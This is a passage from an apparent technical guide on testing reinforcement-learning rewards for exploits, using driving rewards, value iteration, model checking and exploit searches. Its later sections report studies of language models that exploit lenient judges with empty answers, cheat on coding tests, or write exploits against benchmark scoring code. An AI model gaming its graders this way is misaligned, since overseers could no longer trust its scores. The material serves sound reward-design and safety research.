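where G is the return. The designer can then compare p with the risk that people accept in the same situation.

Plausible reward numbers can imply far less caution than a human driver would show. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car receives 25 for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If these were the only terms and parking earned 0, driving would score better than parking on average whenever the chance of hitting someone was below 62.5%. The full reward has other terms, and the system may control risk in other ways, so this calculation doesn't show how dangerous the trained car is.

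Designers have little to guide them in choosing a penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes penalties that designers set by hand and others that grow with damage or impact speed. It finds that existing safety standards don't define safety in a way designers could use in a reward. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one statistical death at $11.6 million. If a completed trip is worth $20, the indifference point would be a fatal crash probability of about 1 in 580,000 per trip.

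Designers also have a practical reason to keep penalties small. *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that if the penalty for straying from the route is too high, the car tends to wait for the episode to run out. An agent that can't drive yet may learn not to move and so never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

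A designer can't predict how often the agent will crash from the indifference point alone. If the agent can avoid crashes without completing fewer trips, the optimum under the 1-and-−20 reward is never to crash. The low penalty matters when driving safely does reduce the number of trips. Suppose a careful car completes 10 trips an hour without crashing, while a faster one attempts 11 and crashes on one trip in 250. The faster car averages about 10.08 points an hour, slightly more than the careful one's 10. To predict this, the designer would have to know how much caution slows the car, which isn't part of the indifference calculation.

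### Whether ending early pays

Ending an episode cuts off all later rewards, including negative ones. Suppose a walking robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for falling, and earns 20 at a goal 40 steps away. Walking there scores −40 + 20 = −20, while falling at once scores −10, so the best policy is to fall at once. Walking to the goal is better only if the goal reward and the fall penalty add up to more than the 40 points lost on the way, and here they add up to 30.

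The designer can fix this by raising the fall penalty above 20 or the goal reward above 30. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot should also walk, because arriving is worth about −9.5 and falling at once is still worth −10. But without discounting, nobody would see a problem on a test course with the goal 25 steps away, because the robot would score −5 for arriving.

Designers have good reason to penalise each step despite this danger. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby and Zhou (2022) found that penalising every step led to faster learning in small environments than rewarding the goal.

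Positive rewards can have the opposite effect. The robot might earn 1 point for every step it stays upright and 20 for reaching the goal, with a limit of 200 steps. It would then score 60 by arriving after 40 steps, but 200 by standing still until time runs out.

A reward for success alone can also favour haste when a successful episode ends early. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that a success worth 1 after T steps has a discounted value of γᵀ, so the agent gains by succeeding sooner as well as more often. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a plan that takes 10 steps and works 70% of the time is worth 0.63, more than the 0.55 for a plan that takes 60 steps and always works. Setting γ to 1 removes this bias, as does giving the reward at the end of an episode of fixed length.

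The sums should include situations where the agent is stuck. Knox and colleagues list the terms of a published reward for driving through a roundabout. The car loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 1 point for leaving its lane, which ends the episode. At the best speed on a clear road it earns 4.9 points every tenth of a second, so ending the episode early would lower its score. But a car that is blocked for the rest of the episode loses 1 point per second by waiting, so with more than a second left it scores higher by leaving its lane.

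### Ranking episodes by hand

The designer can also write down a few complete episodes, rank them sensibly, and calculate the return of each. If the returns put any pair in the wrong order, the reward has a flaw, though not necessarily a serious one. The alignment coefficient turns the comparison into a score, but one serious disagreement may be enough to reject a reward. The list should include episodes in which the agent does nothing and ones in which it fails quickly, because designers who think only about degrees of success are likely to leave these out.

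In an example from Knox and colleagues, a car's reward for progress is the share of its route that it covers. One car always stops exactly halfway. Another completes half its trips and declines to start the rest. Both earn 0.5 on average, but commuters would much rather have a ride cancelled half the time than always be dropped off halfway. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two cars, even though its only term measures something people want.

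A designer can check a suspected exploit the same way. The designer takes an episode with the unwanted behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and compares the returns. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

### How published driving rewards did

Knox and colleagues applied eight checks to rewards from 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. These were all the papers they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the authors to fill in what was missing. Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

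| Check | What the designer looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive instead of for outcomes, without a guarantee | 13 of 19 publications used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | A pair of episodes that the reward ranks against human consensus | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | A tolerance for risk that people would reject | All 9 allowed more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
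| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one milder one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that the reward omits | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes to the reward made to get better behaviour from an agent | 8 of 8 authors who described their process |
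| Incomplete description | Missing reward terms, discount factor, ending rules or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms included rewards for overtaking and for keeping away from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes and for not steering straight. The behavior these terms encourage usually goes along with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the optimal policies.

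For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards. The table lists the seven that give the crash a higher return. The rewards use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Penalty for hitting a vehicle | Staying parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
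|---|---|---|---|---|
| General town driving | 0.00002 at full damage | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 10 | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, first learned by imitation | 100 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Highway | 10 | 0 | about 670 | about 1,360 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Town driving from camera images | 1 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| Racing video game | none | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

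Most of these reward functions weight speed or distance so heavily that the collision penalty hardly affects the total. In the first row, the car gets 1 point per metre, and the penalty for a collision that destroys it is smaller than the reward for driving one millimetre. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should judge the racing game by the standards of real roads.

Under all seven rewards, a completed trip scores at least about twice as much as a crash halfway, so the best policy for a car that can drive safely is still to complete the trip, despite the wrong order. The error matters for a car that can't drive safely, perhaps because of ice or fog, since it would score higher by setting off than by staying put.

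Parking scores higher than crashing under the other two rewards, so Knox and colleagues calculated their indifference points. A reward for crossing intersections made driving worthwhile if at least 83.5% of trips succeeded, or about one collision every 0.11 km. A reward for driving through crowds required 96.2%, or one collision every 1.02 km. For comparison, they multiplied the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. Even the stricter reward favoured driving for a car that crashed at 2,000 times the resulting rate.

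These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume many of the distances and speeds. They also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They expect the pattern to hold under other reasonable assumptions, and a factor of 2,000 is large enough to withstand sizable errors. The comparison also treats all collisions as equal, and the results are better evidence about research practice up to 2020 than about cars on the road today.

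Trial and error helps explain how such rewards could survive. All eight authors who described their process had written a weighted sum and then adjusted its weights or terms until the agent drove well enough. Knox and colleagues suspect this is also why they found no catastrophic loopholes, since a designer who saw one would have changed the reward. In the milder loophole, a racing car stayed in the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, instead of taking the fastest line. Adjusting a reward until an agent behaves well also risks the overfitting that Booth and colleagues later confirmed. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate when tuning a separate shaping term, or when an agent's behaviour teaches the designer something new about what the task requires.

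### Behaviours that nobody lists

A reward can pass all these checks and still have an exploit. The StarCraft reward for winning had no loop to repeat and gave no benefit for losing early, and anyone ranking episodes by hand would have put a win above a defeat, as the reward did. To catch the handover, the designer would have had to include in the ranking a win in which the built-in computer player did the fighting. The checks for indifference points and early endings have the same limitation, because the designer has to supply the outcomes to compare.

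The shaping guarantee holds without such a list because the potentials cancel along every path the agent could take, including paths nobody has imagined. But it covers only what the shaping term adds, so if the best policy under the unshaped reward is an exploit, it is still the best policy after shaping.

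## Computing the optimum in a small model

Most checks done on paper compare behaviours that the designer has thought of. If the designer can reduce the environment to a few thousand situations (states), a computer can find the best policy in that reduced version, even if nobody has thought of it.

A state has to record everything that affects what can happen next. In the boat race with returning targets and a 200-step limit, the boat's position and the number of steps left are enough if each target returns before the boat comes round again. The number of steps left matters because another lap may be worthwhile with 100 steps left but not with 10. Twenty positions and 200 step counts give 4,000 states. Hungry-Thirsty has at most 64 states (16 cells, hungry or not, thirsty or not).

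### A discount factor that reverses the optimum

Even a model with two states can have a surprising optimum. At Start, the agent can circle, which earns 1 point and returns it to Start, or go, which earns nothing and moves it to the second state. There it finishes, which earns 10 points and ends the episode. There is no time limit. With discount factor γ, circling forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Going at once is worth 10γ, because the 10 points arrive one step later.

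| Discount factor γ | Circle forever | Go and finish | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1 | Circle |
| 0.8 | 5 | 8 | Go |
| 0.88 | 8.33 | 8.8 | Go |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | Circle |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | Circle |

An agent that circles a few times and then goes earns an amount between the two values, so no mixture beats both. The two policies tie when 10γ² − 10γ + 1 = 0, or at γ ≈ 0.113 and γ ≈ 0.887. Below 0.113, the agent discounts the future so heavily that it prefers 1 point now to 10 points a step later.

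The discount factor is not in the text of the reward, and engineers often choose it along with the settings of the learning algorithm. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 to make the agent plan further ahead would change the optimum from finishing to never finishing.

### Value iteration

For larger models, a computer uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a state as the highest expected return the agent can get from there:

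V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The bracket therefore contains the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the computer solves it by value iteration. It first sets every value to zero, then repeatedly works out the right-hand side for every state and takes the results as the new values.

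In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the second state is worth 10 from the first sweep onwards. The estimates for Start change as follows.

| Sweep | Circle | Go | New value of Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 9 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 9.19 | 9 | 9.19 |
| 20 | 9.85 | 9 | 9.85 |

Each sweep extends the calculation by one step, so after n sweeps the value is the best return possible in n steps. Two steps are just enough for the agent to finish, and going looks far better. The preference reverses at the third sweep, and the value then approaches 10. Once the values settle, the best policy is to take the action with the largest bracketed value in each state.

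Programs usually stop when the values barely change between sweeps, which can be too early. With γ at 0.99, a program that stopped once the change fell below 0.1 would report about 90 for Start instead of 100. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) warns that this error affects practical benchmarks as well as contrived cases, and presents a version of value iteration with a reliable stopping rule. Programs also take longer when γ is high. According to Littman and colleagues, the number of sweeps can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) × log(1/(1 − γ)) in the worst case, so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 could require about 15 times as many.

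For a task with a time limit and no discounting, the optimum can be computed in one pass backwards from the last step. Suppose the boat has just completed a lap. With 10 steps left, it earns 50 by finishing or 30 by doing another lap, so it should finish. With 20 left, it earns 80 by doing a lap and then finishing. Each further 10 steps adds another lap and another 30, so with 200 steps left the best plan is nineteen laps and then finishing, for a total of 620. The computation finds this plan without anyone having to suggest it.

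### Counting visits

The same optimum also comes from a linear program, which is more useful for finding exploits. Here the unknowns are visit counts instead of values. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, so that the return is again a sum of visits times rewards, Σ x(s, a) × R(s, a). The counts must be non-negative and consistent with the environment, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there:

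Σ x(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The left side adds up the actions taken in s, start(s) is the probability that the episode begins there, and the last sum counts arrivals from all states.

In the two-state example, let c, g and f be the counts for circling, going and finishing. The constraints are c + g = 1 + γc and f = γg, and the return is c + 10f. With γ at 0.9, substituting gives a return of 9 + 0.1c, where c can be anything from 0 to 10, so the best c is 10. With γ at 0.8, the return is 8 − 0.6c, so the best c is 0.

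The designer turns counts back into a policy by dividing each action's count by the total for its state. As *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes, the choice of action is arbitrary in states whose total is zero, because the agent never reaches them.

Value iteration, or a refinement of it, is usually a better choice than the linear program for finding the optimum alone. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues compared the main methods on three sets of benchmarks in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* and called one such refinement a sensible default. The main advantage of the linear program, according to *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011), is that further limits on the policy can be added as constraints.

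### The worst policy that still scores well

A designer who knows the optimum knows about one policy, but training may settle on another that scores almost as well. The linear program can search all of these near-optimal policies for the one that does worst at the intended task. The designer first computes the best possible return B and chooses a margin ε. The second step keeps the constraints on visits and solves

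minimise Σ x(s, a) T(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) R(s, a) ≥ B − ε

where T measures success at the intended task.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.88 and T equal to 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else, the optimum is to go at once, which scores 8.8. A designer who looked only at the optimum would be satisfied. But the return is 8.8 − 0.056c, and circling forever scores 8.33, about 5% less, so with a margin of 6% the program returns a policy that never finishes. A training run that ended slightly short of the optimum could produce that policy.

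With a margin of 1%, the worst policy circles some of the time, and the discounted count of finishes drops from 0.88 to 0.71. The program finds this policy because it allows random choices, which the best policy under an added constraint may need. An agent can almost always mix in a little bad behaviour while losing little reward, so the designer should look at how far T falls, not whether it falls. The discounted count also doesn't distinguish failure from delay. An agent that flips a coin at the start and then either finishes or circles forever can have the same counts as one that always finishes late.

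A designer who can write T may need R for training, because T can be too sparse to learn from. A sparse T can still be good enough for a check. The standard algorithm learned nothing from Popov and colleagues' reward of 1 for a stacked brick, yet in a small model that reward would separate stacking from every substitute. But the check can't reveal problems that T leaves out. If the designer forgets safety in both R and T, the program won't be any more likely to return a policy because it is unsafe.

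Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, build a similar worst case into the design of rewards. Given an original reward and a list of forbidden actions, they look for the smallest change to the reward that makes every near-optimal deterministic policy avoid those actions. Finding that change, or even getting close to it, is NP-hard, so researchers expect no fast method for all cases. A designer can efficiently test a reward in a small model but may have no efficient way to find the smallest safe repair, though a larger repair may be enough in practice.

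### Ready-made tools

Designers can use existing tools such as PRISM and Storm instead of writing these programs themselves. Both are probabilistic model checkers, which take a precise description of a system with random behaviour and compute answers to questions about it. Engineers use such tools to verify safety-critical systems. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes a 2023 competition in which 19 tools took part.

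The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game called Orchard. Players roll a die and pick fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. Their only decision is which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. The full game has 22,469 states. The model checker Storm calculated that the best strategy wins 63.1% of the time, and that games last between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average, depending on how people play.

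Volk and colleagues also measured how often the winning strategy collected all the cherries before the raven arrived. It did so in 77% of games, compared with 91% for a strategy aimed at cherries. A designer can likewise measure how well a reward's best policy does the intended task. For near-optimal policies, the tutorial has a query with the same form as the second linear program, which finds the longest average game among strategies that win at least 60% of the time.

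PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties* describes how to write such queries. The two-state check with a 1% margin would look like this:

`multi(R{"finish"}min=? [ C ], R{"score"}>=8.712 [ C ])`

The query computes the lowest expected number of finishes among policies that score at least 8.712. Such queries add up undiscounted rewards, so the designer has to build the discount factor into the model. A 12% chance that the episode ends after each action has the same effect on expected returns as a discount factor of 0.88. Penalties also need care, because Volk and colleagues use only non-negative rewards. Adding a constant to every step's reward to remove negative numbers may change the optimum, since longer episodes then collect the constant more often.

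The answer may also be hard to read. Storm returns a policy as a list with an action for every state, and a designer has to work out what behaviour the list describes. When Volk and colleagues converted their Orchard strategy into a decision tree, it had 15 layers, partly because Storm had chosen arbitrarily between equally good moves. They got a small tree only after adding tests for which fruit was most plentiful and searching for a strategy that a small tree with those tests could represent. The resulting rule was to take whichever fruit had the most left.

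### A miniature boat race

DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of tiny environments, each with a reward that the agent receives and a separate performance score that it never sees. One of them, an early small model of an exploit, is a version of CoastRunners in which the boat moves around a ring of eight cells. Four of these are corners, and the four between them carry arrows pointing clockwise. The code, *ai_safety_gridworlds*, subtracts 1 point for every move and adds 3 for entering an arrow cell clockwise. An episode lasts 100 moves, and the hidden score measures net clockwise movement.

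From a corner, the boat gains 2 points by moving clockwise onto an arrow and then loses 1 by moving on to the next corner, which adds up to 50 over 100 moves. It also gets 50 if it steps back to the corner it came from each time, losing the same 1 point, and enters the same arrow again. The maximum is 50 because no two arrows are adjacent. The hidden score is 100 for going round and 0 for going back and forth.

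The model is small enough to list every optimal policy that always makes the same choice in the same cell. Each corner has one best move, and at each arrow going forward and going back are equally good, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. Only the one that goes forward from all four arrows completes a lap. Value iteration could return that policy and falsely reassure the designer, but the second linear program would find the back-and-forth policies even with a margin of zero.

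Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, 20 times each for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn high reward and to go back and forth instead of racing. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 although the environment has none, but this can't explain the result, since the two behaviours earn the same rewards in the same order and so tie at every discount factor. The experiment doesn't test the researchers' foresight, because they knew about the original boat race and built the flaw in on purpose.

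### Exploits that disappear from a small model

When designers reduce an environment to a small model, they decide which facts to keep. The computer can then work out only what follows from those facts. The table sorts the nine documented cases by whether a model of a few thousand states would probably have revealed the exploit.

| Case | Revealed? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Yes | The model only has to let the agent ride away from the goal |
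| CoastRunners | Yes | The designer must include the returning targets |
| StarCraft shields | Yes | The designer must include the regrowing shields |
| NetHack camping | Possibly | The risk of dying at each depth must match a weak player's |
| Lego brick | Possibly | The state must record which way up the brick is |
| Pokemon flowers | Unlikely | The state must record which screens the agent has seen |
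| Humanoid | No | The body has too many possible postures |
| StarCraft handover | No | The exploit depends on how the benchmark connects to the game |
| Evolved radio | No | The signals come from equipment outside the experiment |

The method works best for rewards that an agent can collect again. Even there, a simplified model can leave out the exploit. Giving each unit in the StarCraft battle a single health total that only falls would have removed it. Similarly, a designer thinking about stacking might record only where each brick is, which would leave out the brick exploit. The Pokemon model would grow quickly, because even 12 screens, each seen or unseen, have 4,096 combinations.

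A small model usually leaves out bugs, because the designer writes down how the simulator is supposed to work. It also leaves out sensor exploits if it treats a measurement as the thing being measured. Another of Leike and colleagues' environments rewards the agent for tomatoes that appear watered, and the agent can put a bucket over its head that makes every plant look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. If a designer had modelled each plant as wet or dry and rewarded the wet ones, the computed optimum would have been to water the plants. A model whose time steps are too long also misses exploits that depend on fine timing. For example, a model with one-second steps can't represent the 2-millisecond sample that the evolved radio exploited.

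If the designer knows about a fact but not its exact size, the model can use a range. In one version of Orchard, Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die with a range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best chance of winning was 80% when the probabilities favoured the players and 43% when they went against them. A designer looking for exploits should use the favourable setting, since it shows how well a behaviour could score if the uncertain facts suited it.

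The model can also keep some of the simulator's bugs. Storm's companion library builds the list of states by calling a function that returns the possible next states, which the user normally writes by hand. If the simulator is small enough and its own code can serve as this function, the model will follow what the code does instead of what the designer believes it does. This is practical for a gridworld, but the list of states for StarCraft or a simulated humanoid would never be complete, so the designer has to run the simulator itself and search it for exploits.

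## Searching for exploits before the real training run

When an environment is too large to solve exactly, a designer can still use an optimiser to search its simulator for behaviour that scores high but fails the task. The table gives a procedure for control, robotics and game tasks. Its resource estimates are rough guesses for a simulator that runs on one computer.

| Step | Cost | What it finds | How it fails |
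|---|---|---|---|
| Write down a prediction and a separate measure of the task | An hour or two | False beliefs, once a run contradicts them | The measure may omit what the reward omits |
| Script useless policies and score them | Minutes per policy | Reward for standing still, looping or quitting | Some behaviours are hard to imagine or to program |
| Train briefly with several seeds and algorithms | Hours of computing | Exploits that are easy to learn | Most runs may settle on the same behaviour |
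| Watch the highest-scoring episodes | Minutes per episode | Exploits that an average hides | Some failures don't show on video |
| Repair the reward and start again | All of the above | Exploits that the first one concealed | An old exploit may stay hidden by luck |

### Predictions and a separate measure

A prediction should cover both behaviour and score. For the boat race, a designer might predict that the boat will hit each target once, finish in about 20 steps and score 80. The designer should also list suspected exploits and estimate the score each would get.

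A designer can't tell from a list of exploits alone which one an agent will learn. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this with a language model that earned reward whenever a second model, the judge, marked its answer to a maths problem as correct. Some judges accept answers with no content. Before training, the researchers measured how often the starting model gave each of 14 kinds of empty answer and how often the judge accepted each kind, then multiplied the two numbers. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest product took hold first. The kind the judge accepted most often took hold first in only six of them.

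For ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues predicted which exploit would appear first and a range of training steps in which it would appear. They named the right exploit in nine runs, and in all nine it appeared within the predicted range.

The experiment made forecasting easier than it would normally be. The original model gave empty answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for training to reinforce, so the researchers first taught it to give them more often. They also knew all 14 kinds of exploit in advance and only had to rank them. A designer of a robot or game reward could make a similar estimate by counting how often an untrained agent happens to use each suspected exploit, but the experiment doesn't show how well this would work outside language models.

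The separate measure of the task must stay out of training. It can be a simple list of things that should never happen. If the designer keeps adjusting the reward until this measure looks good, the measure becomes a second proxy, so it is worth saving one or two checks for the end.

### Useless policies worth scripting

A designer can often write a useless policy in a few lines of code. Good candidates include standing still, repeating one action, acting at random, ending the episode as fast as possible, and going back and forth just short of the goal. The designer also needs one competent attempt at the task for comparison. If standing still earns 70% as much as that attempt, an agent that struggles with the task may well learn to stand still. The humanoid policies that hopped backwards and rocked in place were short scripts like these.

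*HERALD* (2026) tests rewards for language models that must look up evidence before answering. It uses the same paired comparison that a designer can do on paper. Each test pairs a reasonable original with a copy edited to break a rule, and checks whether the reward scores the copy higher.

Scripts don't help much with behaviour that is hard to program. Few people could have written the humanoid's hip-gliding gait by hand, even if they had thought of it, so the designer also needs to search for exploits with a learning algorithm.

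### Short training runs

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of an ice hockey video game. Their agent controlled one attacker and earned reward for goals, plus shaping rewards for moving the puck closer and taking promising shots. It used a human player's buttons and sticks and could act only every fifth frame, so that people could reproduce what it found.

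They first trained the agent 20 times with different random seeds, which change its starting network and the game's chance events. Each run took between 16 and 152 minutes on a single PC. The runs found only two strategies. Nine ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal, and eleven with a backhand shot from the right.

Extra seeds help more when training finds an exploit by luck. If one run in ten finds it, five runs will all miss it 59% of the time and 20 runs will all miss it 12% of the time.

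A trial can also be too short to reveal an exploit. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs in which language models solved coding problems and could cheat in known ways. They recorded the first step at which a model cheated in at least half of its attempts. This step varied considerably, even between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to predict the typical step in five others, the average error was 24%.

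Cheating took over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, so a trial that saves compute by making fewer attempts than the real run could end before the exploit appears. Deng and colleagues built a simulator of this process from ten runs of a small model. It predicted the typical step at which cheating would take over in a larger model, with an error of 11%. But it can only forecast when a detectable exploit will become dominant, so it can't reveal an unknown one.

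Deng and colleagues also compared runs that started from different models, and found that a model that cheats more often at the start doesn't necessarily reach the halfway mark sooner. This needn't conflict with the forecasts by Lyu and colleagues, who compared different exploits within one run.

Trials should include hard problems. In the experiment with judges, the model learned exploits in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems after being taught to give empty answers, and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. Honest answers rarely earn reward on hard problems, so an empty answer that does earn it has a larger effect on training.

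Using more than one learning algorithm also helps, because a reward can look safe when one algorithm fails to find the exploit. Fuchs and colleagues chose the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm partly because it encourages varied actions during training. A designer could also try an evolutionary algorithm, like the one that produced the radio circuit, in case it finds different behaviour.

### The best episodes

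Suppose the boat scores 80 in 995 trial episodes and 620 in the other five, when it happens to keep circling. Its average of 82.7 would not look unusual, but further training will favour the circling. A designer should therefore sort the episodes by return and watch the top few, including those from early in training.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes this kind of inspection during training, on a much larger scale. Every one to three days, the researchers checked 10,000 to 100,000 sessions from 147 environments. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the work that had earned the reward and examined what it did. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which is usually the score an agent gets by always giving the same answer.

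Judging a robot's behavior from video is less reliable for some tasks than for others. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the correlation between people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task and the benchmark's score was 0.78 for robot arms, but only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids. Some of the disagreement came from flaws in the benchmark's rewards, but forces and speeds are also hard to judge by eye, so the designer should plot them alongside the video.

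### Searches that reward variety

An ordinary training run usually settles on one way to earn reward, but a designer looking for exploits wants to see as many as possible. Novelty search ignores the reward and favours behaviour unlike anything it has found so far. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that novelty search is well suited to finding failures, because a pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close an agent came to failing. A related method, MAP-Elites, divides behaviours into a grid by a few measured characteristics and keeps the highest-scoring behaviour in each cell.

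A grid can preserve behaviour that ordinary training would abandon. A humanoid that can already walk will probably earn less at first if it lies down, so ordinary training will return it to walking. In a grid sorted by foot contact, a fallen humanoid competes only with others that use their feet equally little, so the search can keep improving it until it moves well. The team that discovered hip-gliding used a search of this kind.

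The designer has to choose characteristics that separate unusual behaviour from normal behaviour, but doesn't need to know what the exploit is. If the grid had sorted gaits only by speed, a fallen humanoid would have shared a cell with slow walkers, and one of them might have replaced it. Adding characteristics quickly increases the computation needed, since four of them with ten levels each make 10,000 cells.

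Fuchs and colleagues used a simpler method, training agents one after another. Once an agent had settled on a strategy, later agents earned nothing for scoring with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same spot. Ten rounds took 14 hours with one seed and produced ten strategies, including the two from ordinary training. Thirty rounds with another seed took 48 hours, but the last 11 rounds produced only three usable strategies.

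Six of the strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had found in that version of the game. People still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were fair ways to score. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that testers can start with a list of strategies they already know and want. A designer testing a reward could put the intended behaviour on such a list, so that agents earn reward only for doing something else.

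The rule for what counts as different can have loopholes too. Some agents scored without taking a shot, and the program at first missed these strategies because it logged only shots. Another agent shot from two places, depending on where it started. The program excluded only the area around the average position, so about a third of that agent's goals could still earn reward in later rounds.

### Environments where plausible rewards disagree

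A search can also vary the environment. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, assume that a designer's reward works in the environments the designer has examined but may fail in others. As in the earlier study by Ratner and colleagues, a program treats the designer's weights as evidence about the true ones. Many different weights would fit the evidence, so the program keeps a large sample of them and looks for the environment that would best tell them apart:

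information gain(M) = H(w) − E[H(w | new design for M)]

H measures uncertainty about the true weights w, and the second term is the uncertainty expected to remain after the designer writes a reward that works in environment M.

Suppose two rewards are still plausible. Both give a car 5 points for overtaking, but one subtracts 2 points and the other 10 for each unit of closeness to another vehicle. If overtaking involves no closeness, it is the better choice under both rewards. In dense traffic, with a closeness of 3, it scores −1 under the first and −25 under the second, so waiting is better under both. The designer's answer is most informative on a road between these extremes. With a closeness of 1, overtaking scores 3 under the first reward and −5 under the second, so the designer's choice between overtaking and waiting would show which reward is right.

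He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway, where a car had to merge left among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and closeness to other cars. The cars and cones could be arranged in about 274,000 ways, too many for a designer to check. To propose each new environment, the program planned the car's path for 500 sets of weights in 64 candidate environments. These 32,000 planning problems took about four minutes because the computer could solve hundreds at once. Solving them one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours.

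With simulated designers, this method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the hardest ones (those with vehicles and cones closest to the car). One environment it proposed was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which someone looking for difficult traffic would have had little reason to test. The current reward led the car to crash there.

The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts from their institution and gave them ten minutes to learn the features. The experts designed rewards over four rounds, with three ways of choosing environments and three random seeds, for a total of 36 designs. He and Dragan checked the results for seven kinds of violation: driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering too hard, hitting a vehicle, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. Rewards designed with the program's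 proposals produced the fewest violations on average in new environments.

The seven criteria played no part in the reward or the search, so He and Dragan could use them as a separate measure of the task. But the criteria missed some bad driving. Several of the proposals that experts rated most clearly as edge cases, including some in which the car narrowly avoided a collision, broke none of them.

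The program can also overlook a missing feature. It looks for disagreement between rewards built from the same features, so if all of them omit something important, the search does not favor environments that would expose the omission. The designer can add a feature, but only after noticing that it is missing. The method also needs a fast planner, because the search would be impractical if each of the 32,000 planning problems required its own training run. He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning.

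### Language models as reviewers of reward code

A language model can read the code for a reward and its environment and propose exploits before anyone trains an agent. Most available measurements come from coding tasks, where automatic tests decide whether an agent's work earns reward.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a system in which an AI coding agent studies a benchmark's scoring code, lists possible flaws, then writes and runs an exploit. The system found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Running an exploit proves that it scores well, but someone must still check that it fails to do the task.

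This second check matters because some supposed exploits turn out to be correct solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write faulty fixes that would pass the tests for 49 programming tasks, then ran each fix and compared its behaviour with that of a known correct solution. Of the supposed exploits that passed, 31% were in fact the correct solution when the models couldn't see any of it, compared with 4% when they could see part of it. The model calls for these attacks and checks cost about $14.

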